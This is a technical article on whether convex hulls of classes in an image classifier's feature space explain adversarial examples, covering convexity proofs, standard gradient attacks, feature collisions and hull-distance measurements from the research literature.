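# Convex hulls of classes in feature space and adversarial examples

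## Feature space, convex hulls and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "airplane". It converts the image into a much shorter list of numbers, called the image's features, and chooses the class from those numbers alone. The convex hull of a class is the smallest convex region of feature space that contains the features of all its training images. Some researchers use these hulls to explain adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that lead a classifier to a wrong answer. They propose, roughly, that an altered image receives a wrong class because its features have moved toward the hull of that class, and that an attacker can aim for such a move directly. The idea is hard to judge largely because different papers use the same words in different senses, especially "noise"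 and "latent".

### From pixels to class scores

A digital image is a vector x with one entry for each pixel and colour channel. A handwritten digit from MNIST, an old and easy test collection, has 784 entries, and a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 3,072. The network passes x through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector of activations from the output of the layer before. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the final scores, and the space of its activation vectors is a feature space. The predicted class depends most directly on the last hidden layer, and "feature space" without further qualification refers to the space of that layer. The feature vector of the image x is written f(x). *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) studied a standard 20-layer network for CIFAR-10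 whose last hidden layer has 64 units, so f(x) condenses 3,072 numbers into 64.

One linear layer does the rest. For each class k it holds a vector of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and it computes the score

zₖ = wₖ · f(x) + bₖ

The predicted class is the one with the highest score. A softmax usually then rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, but this keeps their order the same and so doesn't change the prediction.

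The scores divide feature space into decision regions, each the set of points that the classifier assigns to one class. A decision boundary is where two classes tie for the highest score, and the margin of a point is its distance to the nearest boundary. In feature space, classes i and j have equal scores on the flat surface (wᵢ − wⱼ) · u + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0, and the distance from a feature vector u to this surface is |zᵢ − zⱼ| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. (Features usually cannot be negative, but the nearest point on the surface may have negative coordinates, so Yousefzadeh requires nonnegative features and solves a small optimisation problem instead.) Pixel space also has decision regions and boundaries, but f makes the boundaries curved, and no such formula gives the margin. A margin is therefore hard to interpret unless the space is specified.

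Mapping features back to images is much harder. Yousefzadeh points out that f has no ready inverse and is not one-to-one. Pooling layers keep only the maximum or average of each small patch of values, so they can map many different images to the same features. An arbitrary point in feature space may also correspond to no image.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave a reason to study feature space as a whole rather than one feature at a time. They collected the images that most strongly activate a single unit, then did the same for random combinations of units. The images for a random combination resembled one another much as the images for a single unit did. They took this to mean that the content is in the space of activations as a whole, and that individual units have no special role.

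### Class hulls and the training-set hull

Take three points in a plane. Any weighted average of them, with weights that are zero or positive and sum to 1, lies in the triangle that has the three points as corners, and every point of the triangle is such an average. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 give a corner, ½, ½ and 0 the middle of a side, and three equal weights the centre. The triangle is the convex hull of the points. A fourth point inside it would change nothing, while a fourth point outside would enlarge the hull. For n feature vectors in any number of dimensions the definition stays the same:

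hull = { α₁f(x₁) + … + αₙf(xₙ) : every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1 }

The hull depends on which images go into the list. The training images of one class give a class hull, and all the training images together give the training-set hull. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so it has ten class hulls built from 5,000 points each and one training-set hull built from 50,000. The training-set hull contains all the class hulls and the space between them. If the features of two classes form two separate triangles side by side, a point halfway between the triangles is in the training-set hull but in neither class hull.

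Yousefzadeh measures distances to the convex hull of the whole training set, but the explanation of attacks requires the hulls of individual classes, and results about one rarely apply to the other. A point outside the training-set hull is also outside every class hull, but moving it toward the training-set hull does not necessarily move it toward any particular class.

A class's convex hull also need not match its decision region, because the training images determine the hull and the weights of the last layer determine the region.

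### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a network misclassifies after a barely perceptible, deliberately computed change. The usage has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that comes from a small, well-crafted change to a real one and makes the model err, such as a picture that still looks like a panda but gets another label. Human judgment determines the correct label, so if someone repaints a cat until it looks like a dog, "dog" is the correct answer and the picture is not an adversarial example.

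An attack is targeted if it aims at one chosen wrong class and untargeted if any wrong class will do. The original attack, by Szegedy and colleagues, was targeted. They looked for the smallest change r to an image x such that the network gives x + r a chosen label and x + r is still a valid image. With changes that are hard to see, they made AlexNet, an early network for photographs, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich".

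The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs that end in the target class (for a targeted attack) or in any wrong class (for an untargeted one). Because it counts only labels, an attack could score well even if it made every image unrecognisable. If the classifier already mislabels 10 per cent of the test images, an untargeted attack that changes nothing has a 10 per cent success rate.

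No formula captures what a person would still recognise, so researchers usually limit the size of the change instead, and they call this limit the perturbation budget. Most often it is a number ε that no pixel's change may exceed, and sometimes a cap on the total length of the change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) describe the budget as a set of allowed perturbations that should capture perceptual similarity, and they concede that better notions of similarity than a per-pixel cap are still to come. A small ε keeps the picture recognisable, but a picture can also stay recognisable under changes that exceed ε.

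Three attacks recur in the literature. All three use the model's gradients, which measure how a slight change in each pixel affects the model's output.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient of the loss L (the quantity that training reduces) with respect to the image x, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

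Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and reached very similar loss values every time. They conjecture from this that no attack using only gradients will do much better.

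*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted class, with no size limit fixed in advance. It replaces the class scores with their linear approximations around the current image, which turns the decision region into a polyhedron, and steps to the nearest face. It repeats this until the class changes, then lengthens the total change by 2 per cent to make sure that it crosses the boundary.

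Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool could fool GoogLeNet, a network for photographs, with changes of about 0.2 per cent of the image's length on average. The figure for FGSM was 4.7 per cent, at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90 per cent of images. Neither figure is a true minimum, since DeepFool is a greedy method and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

### Two things called input noise

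*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, describes a method that avoids the limitations of input-space noise by shifting features toward the convex hulls of wrong classes. The description fits the method in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023). A reader could easily conclude from it that shifting features succeeds where input noise fails. That claim can be read in two ways, which should be judged differently.

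Ordinary random noise is a weak attack because it is drawn without using the model, so its direction is arbitrary. Suppose a score is linear in the pixels, with n weights of average magnitude m. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that if every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. If the directions are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected change in the score is then zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of n.

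*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for a linear classifier in d dimensions, the distance to the boundary in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance. The paper extends the result to curved boundaries, provided they do not bend much. √d is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture. But an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of only 1 per cent of the dimensions needs about 10 times the shortest distance, whatever d is.

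Measurements agree with the theory. Szegedy and colleagues computed adversarial changes for a small MNIST network that averaged 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network misclassified every altered image. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of images. With noise of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, the network still classified about half of the images correctly.

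So if "input noise" means random noise, the claim is true but uninformative. It compares a targeted shift with a random one, and the targeting could account for the whole difference. The fair control would be a random shift of the same length in feature space. The last layer is linear in the features, so the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues applies to it. With 64 features, a shift in a random direction has to be roughly 8 times as long as the shortest shift that changes the predicted class, though the constants are loose for a single direction. Random shifts are therefore inefficient in feature space too, but less so than in input space, because feature space has fewer dimensions.

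Shukla and Banerjee instead use "noise" to mean the bounded pixel changes that FGSM and PGD compute from gradients, and "noise margin" to mean the perturbation budget. In this sense, the claim is false for ordinary networks. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM alone, with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9 per cent and that of a deeper network to 89.4 per cent. Classifiers that resist such changes have usually had special training. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples, and it kept 89 per cent accuracy under their strongest attacks, but the same method reached only 46 per cent on CIFAR-10.

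When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, its error under FGSM fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size per pixel left that error at 86 to 90 per cent.

Shukla and Banerjee make a narrower claim, that an attack doesn't need a fixed budget. But their training objective penalises the pixel difference between the original and the altered image, which replaces a hard limit with a soft one. Attacking pixels is also less distinct from attacking features than it sounds. A classifier determines the class from f(x) alone, so every successful pixel attack moves the features across a decision boundary. A hull-based explanation also requires that the features move towards the hull of the class they end up in.

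### Features and latent codes

The term "latent space" causes similar confusion. An autoencoder consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Generators, which produce new images, also start from such a vector. A latent code is the vector that a decoder or generator turns into an image. A classifier's feature vector f(x) is also a short vector inside a network, but the classifier uses it to predict the image's class, and no network decodes it into an image.

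Shukla and Banerjee write "latent (feature) space" as though the terms were interchangeable, and they use "latent space" for both an autoencoder's codes and a late layer of a classifier. The survey by Guo and colleagues uses "latent-space attacks" for both attacks that alter an autoencoder's code and attacks that push a classifier's hidden features toward a target class. Its diagram of an encoder, a shift and a decoder fits only the attacks on codes.

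Experiments that shift a latent code can show different things from experiments that shift f(x). A decoder turns the shifted code into an image, so experimenters can test whether a person still sees the original class and whether an independent classifier errs. But decoders blur and distort, so the image may have changed in ways that have nothing to do with the classifier's features. Shifting f(x) gives a new score as soon as the last layer is applied, but no image. To find one, experimenters must alter the pixels step by step until the image's features come close to the chosen point. This procedure, called feature matching, may fail. Evidence that a shifted code fools a classifier is therefore not evidence about hulls in that classifier's feature space. The two kinds of experiment are most alike when the classifier takes the code itself as its input, as in one of Shukla and Banerjee's set-ups.

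### How hulls came to explain attacks

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, named the closeness of different classes in feature space as the main reason adversarial perturbations exist, and trained networks to keep each class inside its own convex polytope. Researchers first measured hulls for a different purpose, to find out whether a network that classifies a new image is interpolating between its training images or extrapolating beyond them. The hull makes this question precise. Yousefzadeh dates his first report on this question to 2020 and cites related work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun from 2021. In 2022, he compared distances to the training-set hull with distances to the decision boundaries.

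Shukla and Banerjee drew on the 2020 report but built a separate hull for each class and used the hulls to interpret attacks. On their account, a perturbation pushes an image's code out of the hull of its own class and toward the hull of another.

Four kinds of evidence bear on that account. Proofs can establish what must hold in every network whose last layer is linear, but they cover only the features. Measurements show how far apart the hulls are in a particular network, and have to be repeated for each one. Experiments alter a code, an image or the training and count how often the class changes. They are the only direct test of whether a move toward a hull causes the error or merely accompanies it. Visualisations turn features into pictures that a person can inspect, but discard most of the dimensions.

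## What convexity proves about features and leaves open about images

The proofs about class hulls all start from the linear last layer, which gives every decision region a simple shape.

### Why each decision region is convex

Suppose a classifier has two features, f₁ and f₂, and scores class A as 2f₁ and class B as 2f₂. It chooses A wherever f₁ exceeds f₂, which is the region on one side of the diagonal line f₁ = f₂. A straight segment between any two points in that region stays inside it, so A's decision region is convex.

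The general proof is hardly longer. The classifier assigns a feature vector u to class i when zᵢ exceeds every other score. For one rival class k, the gap between the two scores is

g(u) = zᵢ − zₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ) · u + bᵢ − bₖ

The points with g(u) > 0 form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. Take two points u and v in this half-space and a weight t between 0 and 1. Since g is linear apart from a constant, and the weights t and 1 − t sum to 1,

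g(tu + (1 − t)v) = t g(u) + (1 − t) g(v)

The right-hand side is positive because g(u) and g(v) are. The whole segment from u to v therefore lies in the half-space, so the half-space is convex by definition. The region of class i is the intersection of such half-spaces, one for each rival class. If u and v lie in all of them, so does the segment between them, and the region is convex too. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each region is the intersection of nine half-spaces.

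*On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result for a linear layer followed by a softmax.

### What follows for class hulls

The same calculation works for n points as for two. At any weighted average of feature vectors, the gap g equals the same weighted average of their gaps. If the classifier gets every training image of class i right, all these gaps are positive, and so is every weighted average of them. The hull of class i therefore lies inside the decision region of class i. A weighted average also can't be smaller than the smallest value being averaged, so no point of the hull is closer to the surface between i and k than the closest training image of class i.

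If the hulls of classes i and k overlap in the last hidden layer, no choice of weights for the last layer can classify all the training images of both classes correctly. Correct classification would require both zᵢ > zₖ and zₖ > zᵢ at any point in both hulls. In the standard small example, class A has points at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B has points at (0, 1) and (1, 0). Their hulls are the diagonals of a square, which cross in the middle, so no straight line separates the classes.

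One misclassified training image is enough to break the guarantee. In the two-feature classifier above, suppose class A has training images with features (1, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 5). The classifier assigns the last to B because 5 exceeds 1. A's hull also contains the point 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 5) = (1, 3), which the classifier labels B because A scores 2 and B scores 6. If B has a training image with features (1, 3), the hulls of A and B meet as well.

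Even if the network misclassifies some images in a class, the hull of the correctly classified ones still lies inside the class's region. Tětková and colleagues separate data labels, which are the true classes, from model labels, which are the network's predictions. A hull of images that share a model label always lies inside its region, but this would be true even of a network with random weights, so it is not evidence of what the network learned. Explanations of adversarial examples build class hulls from data labels, and these hulls are guaranteed to lie inside their regions only if the network classifies every training image correctly.

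A class's decision region also usually extends beyond its hull, because a hull of finitely many points is bounded and a decision region usually isn't. In *Geometric Universality of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, Zou, Su and colleagues (2018) prove that if a network has more features than classes, every region contains directions in which a feature vector can travel any distance without changing the output probabilities. Common ImageNet networks meet this condition, with 2,048 or 4,096 features for 1,000 classes. A network with 64 features and ten classes has at least 54 independent directions of this kind. The proof allows negative features, which most networks cannot produce, so in practice a feature vector can travel only a limited distance in some of these directions. Even so, a classifier can assign a point to class B with full confidence when the point is far from B's hull.

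### Why earlier layers have no such guarantee

The proof requires a linear step from the features to the scores. Earlier layers have nonlinear steps between them and the scores, most often rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

A network with a single number x as its input is enough to show the effect. Its two features are h₁ = max(x − 1, 0) and h₂ = max(−x − 1, 0), and it gives class A the score h₁ + h₂ and class B a constant ½. The inputs 2 and −2 both belong to A, but their midpoint, 0, belongs to B. On the input line, A's region has two separate pieces, above 1.5 and below −1.5. The inputs 2 and −2 have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their midpoint in feature space, (½, ½), gives A a score of 1, so it belongs to A, as the proof requires.

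The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that a ReLU network's decision region in input space is a union of polyhedra. Each polyhedron is convex, but the union need not be, and it may be disconnected. The survey also reports that a region can be disconnected only if at least one layer has more units than the input has entries. The example meets this condition, with two units for one input.

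Regions in earlier layers may still be nearly convex. Tětková and colleagues tested this by taking pairs of inputs that a network assigned to the same class and marking ten evenly spaced points on the segment between their activations in an earlier layer. They fed these points through the remaining layers and counted how many the network still assigned to that class. They found approximate convexity in all the models they tested, which covered images, sound, text, human movement and blood cells. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the labelled task, generally made the regions more convex.

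This makes the hull picture a reasonable approximation in earlier layers, but doesn't prove that it holds there. The scores average over randomly chosen pairs, whereas the hull argument requires every weighted average of points in a class to stay in that class. A high average score still allows exceptions, which an attacker would search for.

### How far a shift has to go

In the last hidden layer, simple formulas give the effect of a shift. With g as the gap between the scores of classes i and j, the distance from a feature vector f to their boundary is, as before, D = |g(f)| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. The shortest route runs perpendicular to the boundary, along wⱼ − wᵢ. An attacker who heads for a particular target point c takes a different route in general. Along the straight line from f to c, the gap between the two scores changes at a constant rate from g(f) to g(c). If the classifier prefers i at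 f and j at c, the gap reaches zero after a fraction

s = g(f) / (g(f) − g(c))

of the way. With more than two classes, a third class may take over before that. Convexity then adds that no class can win, lose and win again along a straight line. Once the shift has entered the region of the target point, it stays there until it arrives.

In the two-feature classifier, an image of class A has the features (3, 1), so A scores 6 and B scores 2. The training images of B have the features (0, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 3), so their centroid (average) is (⅔, 3⅓). A's score minus B's is 4 at the image and −5⅓ at the centroid, so the scores tie 4 / 9⅓ = 3/7 of the way from the image to the centroid. The tie is at (2, 2), which is √2 (about 1.41) from the image, and the label changes to B just beyond it.

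B's hull is the triangle with B's three training points as corners, and the corner nearest to (3, 1) is (1, 3), at a distance of 2.83. The label therefore changes halfway to the hull. Every point in B's hull gets the label B, because the classifier gets all three training images right, but some points outside the hull get that label too.

A shift can change the label to B while moving the point farther from B's hull. At (5, 6), B scores 12 and A scores 10, so the classifier labels it B, but the point is 4.47 from B's hull, compared with 2.83 for the original image. We can therefore infer from a successful attack that the features crossed a boundary, but not where they lie relative to the hull. Measurements are needed to determine whether the boundary or the hull is usually nearer in a trained network.

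### Why random directions are inefficient

In the example, the line to the centroid happens to be perpendicular to the boundary, so the shift has the shortest possible length, D. In any other direction, the necessary length is D / cos θ, where θ is the angle between the shift and the perpendicular. Shifting toward the corner (0, 3) instead of the centroid increases the necessary length only slightly, from 1.41 to 1.44.

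In many dimensions, a step in a random direction must be much longer than a perpendicular step to reach the boundary. The squared components of a random vector of length 1 in d dimensions sum to 1, so by symmetry each square is 1/d on average. This holds even if one axis is perpendicular to the boundary, so the vector's component in that direction is only about 1/√d in size. The rest of the vector runs parallel to the boundary and doesn't change the gap between the two scores. This is why the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues contains a factor of √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

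That theorem gives explicit constants, but its bounds are loose for a single random direction. If the boundary is flat and d is 3,072, the theorem places the factor between about 17 and 1,800 for 90 per cent of random directions. The median, which can be calculated directly for a flat boundary, is about 82. The bounds become tight only when the attacker can choose the best direction within a random subspace of a few hundred dimensions.

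The extension to curved boundaries requires a smooth boundary and a limit on its curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, the authors take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side of it, and do the same for the other side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest ball that this procedure gives anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0. If r is the distance from the image to the boundary and m is the dimension of the random subspace, the condition is

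κ r ≤ (0.2 / ζ) · (m / d)

where ζ is a constant of at least 1 that depends on m and on the chosen probability. Random noise is the case m = 1. The condition has to tighten as d grows because random noise travels so far sideways. Over a sideways distance of r√d, a surface of curvature κ bends by roughly κr²d/2, and this must be small compared with r for the flat estimate to survive. For CIFAR-10 even the most lenient value, ζ = 1, requires every ball to have a radius of more than 15,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. When the condition holds, the bounds for flat boundaries loosen only slightly, by factors of 0.875 below and 1.45 above.

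κ is hard to measure in a high-dimensional space, so Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction directly. In four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they compared the shortest perturbation within a random subspace with the predicted length, √(d/m) times the shortest perturbation overall. The average ratio of the two stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces as small as a hundredth of the dimensions. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries also looked almost flat, except at corners where the boundaries of different classes meet. A rough curvature estimate from such slices satisfied the condition for subspaces of about a thousandth of the dimensions. These results support the theorem more firmly for mildly random attacks than for a single random direction.

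The boundaries of ReLU networks also have creases, so they are not smooth. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replace the curvature condition with one that allows creases, requiring only that the boundary near the image fit between two parallel flat surfaces. They also cover other kinds of noise, such as noise that changes each pixel independently within fixed limits. If the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any pixel, the factor for a linear classifier with weights w is then of the order of ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by their Euclidean length. This is about 0.8√d for weights in a random direction, or 44 for CIFAR-10. For a classifier that uses only one pixel, the factor is 1, and random noise works nearly as well as an attack. Random noise is therefore much weaker than an attack only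 if the classifier spreads its weights over many pixels.

### What the return to pixels loses

A shift from (3, 1) to just beyond (2, 2) changes the label, but convexity doesn't guarantee any of the other conditions for an adversarial example: some image must have those features, that image must be close to the original, and a person must still call it an A.

The network with one input shows how a feature vector can have no corresponding image. Its feature h₁ is positive only for inputs above 1, and h₂ only for inputs below −1, so no input makes both positive. If A's training inputs are 2 and −2, A's hull is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). No input produces a point strictly between the two ends, so an attacker cannot reach the middle of the hull.

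The same network also maps many inputs to one vector, since every x between −1 and 1 has the features (0, 0). Pooling is therefore not the only cause of such collisions. Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, describe the full set of inputs that share one vector of ReLU activations. Suppose a ReLU layer receives d numbers and N of its units are positive for some target input. Another input has the same activations exactly when it gives each of those N units the same value and keeps every other unit at or below zero before the ReLU. The first condition is N linear equations, and the second is one linear inequality per remaining unit. If N is smaller than d, the solutions of the equations form a flat set of at least d − N dimensions. The inequalities either restrict this set to a convex polytope, which may be unbounded, or leave it whole.

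In the first hidden layer, the d numbers are pixel values. With 784 pixels and 256 units, as in one of the MNIST networks Li and colleagues tested, the flat set has at least 528 dimensions. In a later layer, the polytope lies in the activation space of the previous layer, so its points may again correspond to no image.

They searched for corners of such polytopes by optimising images until their activations nearly equalled those of a target image, a 7. Starting from a different image, they found five pictures that are clearly not 7s, then drew 2,000 random weighted averages of the five. The network classified all 2,000 as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. On ImageNet photographs, they started from a church, built images from patches, and matched their activations in VGG-16, a standard network, to those of a cleaver. VGG-16 classified all 2,000 averages of these images as a cleaver, with an average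 confidence of 0.80.

A feature vector inside the hull of the 7s is therefore no evidence that the image looks like a 7. These collisions also don't show that a small change to the starting image is enough, because the search did not require the result to stay close to it.

### How large the pixel change must be

The relation between the two spaces depends on how strongly the network amplifies pixel changes. The Lipschitz constant L of the feature map is the smallest number for which ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ holds for all images x and all changes δ. Dividing by L gives

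pixel change ≥ feature change / L

An attack has to move the features at least as far as the nearest boundary, so its pixel change is at least D / L. If L is 20, the image in the example needs a pixel change of at least 1.41 / 20, or about 0.07.

This bound can rule out small attacks but cannot prove that one exists. L also describes the worst image and the worst direction, and it is hard to compute for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound on L, but that bound is often so large that the resulting minimum attack size is close to zero. The constant of 6.122 that Yousefzadeh reports for his CIFAR-10 network cannot serve as L because it describes the step from features to scores.

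A linear approximation estimates what is actually needed near one image. For small δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. In a ReLU network the approximation is exact until some unit switches between zero and positive. If J amplifies some pixel direction 20 times, and the features respond along the desired shift, then a shift of 1.41 takes a pixel change of about 0.07. Spread evenly over 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.0013 per value, a third of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. If the amplification is only 0.5, the same shift takes a pixel change of 2.83, forty times as much.

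Amplification differs between directions, so the shortest shift in feature space may not require the smallest pixel change. A shift of 1.41 with an amplification of 2 requires a pixel change of 0.71, while a detour of 4 with an amplification of 20 requires only 0.2. A pixel attack follows the directions that require the least pixel change, and these may lead neither straight to the boundary nor toward any hull. Conversely, when Yousefzadeh computed an image for the boundary point nearest to a cat picture in feature space, the image looked very different from the cat. Small pixel changes cannot produce some shifts at all, because a ReLU feature with a strongly negative input stays at zero.

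### A conjecture about every pair of images

Zou and colleagues suggest that small pixel changes may nevertheless be enough almost everywhere. They conjecture that, for any two images x and x′ with different labels, some image within an imperceptible distance of x has the features f(x′) + θd, where d is one of the directions that leave the outputs unchanged and θ is any number. The classifier would then give this image exactly the output it gives x′. The conjecture covers "most" nonlinear feature maps and excludes last layers in which two decision boundaries are parallel.

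They prove only that the directions d exist. The rest seems plausible because, with ten classes, matching the outputs of x′ takes at most ten equations, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust. But this count doesn't bound the size of the solution, and the conjecture depends entirely on that size. The conjecture also leaves "most" undefined, so a single counterexample would not refute it. If it is true, it weakens the case for hulls, because θ can be large and the matching features can lie far outside the hull of the class they imitate.

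### When an attack leaves the true class unchanged

Recognisability is the hardest requirement to treat mathematically. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) make it exact by assuming that the true class depends on a linear score w* · x, while a trained model uses its own weights ŵ. They call an attack δ consistent if it changes the model's answer but not the true score, which means that δ is perpendicular to w*.

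Let ŵ⊥ be the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to w*. A consistent attack of Euclidean length at most ε exists exactly when

ε ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|

Without the restriction, the condition is ε‖ŵ‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|. Suppose the true label depends only on the first of two coordinates, the model's weights are (0.8, 0.6), and the input is (1, 0). The model's score is 0.8, and an unrestricted attack needs a length of 0.8. A consistent attack may change only the second coordinate, which has weight 0.6, so it needs a length of 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. If the model's weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones, ŵ⊥ would be zero and no consistent attack could succeed.

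If the size of δ is measured differently, a different norm replaces ‖ŵ⊥‖. For Gaussian data, Vilucchio and colleagues also derive the probability that a consistent attack exists. With the budget ε and the alignment between the two sets of weights held fixed, this probability approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows, unless the alignment is perfect. In their setting, training on finite data never produces perfect alignment, so some vulnerability always remains.

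These results assume that the true score is linear, and the probabilities also assume Gaussian data. The condition requires the true score to stay the same, which is stricter than keeping the true label the same, so it understates how many label-preserving attacks exist. No one can check the condition for photographs because their true score is unknown.

It does show that such attacks exploit the part of the model's weights that has no bearing on the truth. By analogy, if a network's features tracked exactly what people see, a shift into B's hull would produce a picture that people also call B, so it would not be an adversarial example. A shift toward a hull can fool the classifier without fooling people only to the extent that the classifier's features respond to things people ignore, and the hull's position does not show how much they do.

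## Measurements of convex hulls in trained networks

The proofs do not establish where the features of real images lie relative to the convex hulls of a trained network. Researchers have measured this in a few networks by solving two standard optimisation problems.

### Membership and distance

Let u be the feature vector of some image. It lies in the hull of n training images if there are weights α₁, …, αₙ such that

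α₁f(x₁) + … + αₙf(xₙ) = u, α₁ + … + αₙ = 1, every αᵢ ≥ 0

This is a linear programme with no objective, since any weights that satisfy the conditions are enough. With 50,000 training images and 64 features, it has 65 equations and 50,000 unknown weights. If no such weights exist, some direction w gives w · u > w · f(xᵢ) for every training image, so a flat surface separates u from the hull.

To find the distance from u to the hull, a quadratic programme looks for the closest weighted average:

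minimise ‖u − (α₁f(x₁) + … + αₙf(xₙ))‖² subject to α₁ + … + αₙ = 1 and every αᵢ ≥ 0

The minimum is zero exactly when u is in the hull. Otherwise, its square root is the distance from u to the hull, and the best weights give the projection of u, which is the closest point in the hull. The problem is convex, so any local minimum a solver finds is also global. In the two-feature example, the image at (3, 1) projects onto the corner of B's hull at (1, 3), which gets all the weight.

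Neither problem requires listing the hull's faces, which would be infeasible because a hull of 50,000 points in 64 dimensions can have about 10¹¹⁵ of them. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) write in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* that finding the faces is NP-hard, while a membership test takes only polynomial time.

*First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (Filippozzi, Gonçalves and Santos, 2021) compared fast ways to run the test. The methods stop as soon as they find a "witness", a point p in the hull that is closer to every training vector than u is. The whole hull then lies on p's side of the flat surface halfway between p and u, which proves that u is outside. It follows that the distance from u to the hull is between half the distance from u to p and the full distance. In the example, the corner (0, 3) is a witness for (3, 1). The two points are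 3.61 apart, so the distance from (3, 1) to B's hull must be between 1.80 and 3.61. The true distance is 2.83.

The methods were timed on a laptop processor using the raw pixels of MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Every test image was outside the convex hull of the training set. The two fastest methods took about 12 and 13 minutes to show this for all 10,000 images, and the slowest took 114 minutes. Computing every projection exactly took almost 9 hours, or about 3 seconds per image.

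In the fastest methods, each step computes one inner product per training vector, so the computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of images and the number of features. The number of steps depends on the geometry. In artificial data with 100 dimensions, the basic version of one method needed two or three steps for points well outside the hull, but more than 5,000 for points just outside it.

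Filippozzi and colleagues assigned each MNIST test image to the class with the nearest convex hull. With witness distances, this took less than 10 minutes and classified 98 per cent of the images correctly. With exact distances, it took more than 4 hours and classified 98.5 per cent correctly.

### Class hulls in fully connected networks

In *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured the convex hulls of classes in hidden layers. They trained four networks, each with four fully connected layers of 1,024 units. One classified MNIST images and another classified CIFAR-10 images. The other two classified nodes in graphs of academic papers, authors and venues, with each node represented by 64 numbers. Training accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 100 per cent, but the CIFAR-10 network's test accuracy was only 46.6 per cent, which is poor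 for that dataset.

The distance from each activation vector to the hull of every other class was computed at every layer. No vector, from training or test data, lay inside another class's hull. Each vector also lay outside the hull of the other vectors in its own class.

Jia and colleagues found this surprising and took it as a sign of what the networks had learned. High dimension is a simpler explanation. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and even a random point would rarely fall inside the hull of so few others. Without the same measurement in an untrained network, the result is weak evidence about what the networks learned.

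The result counts against the version of the hull account in which an attack must move features into the hull of a wrong class. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified more than half of its test images, and one of the networks for academic data misclassified a fifth of its training examples. None of the misclassified examples had a feature vector in the hull of a wrong class. A network can therefore make many ordinary errors without any features entering a wrong hull, and there is no reason to think that adversarial errors require it.

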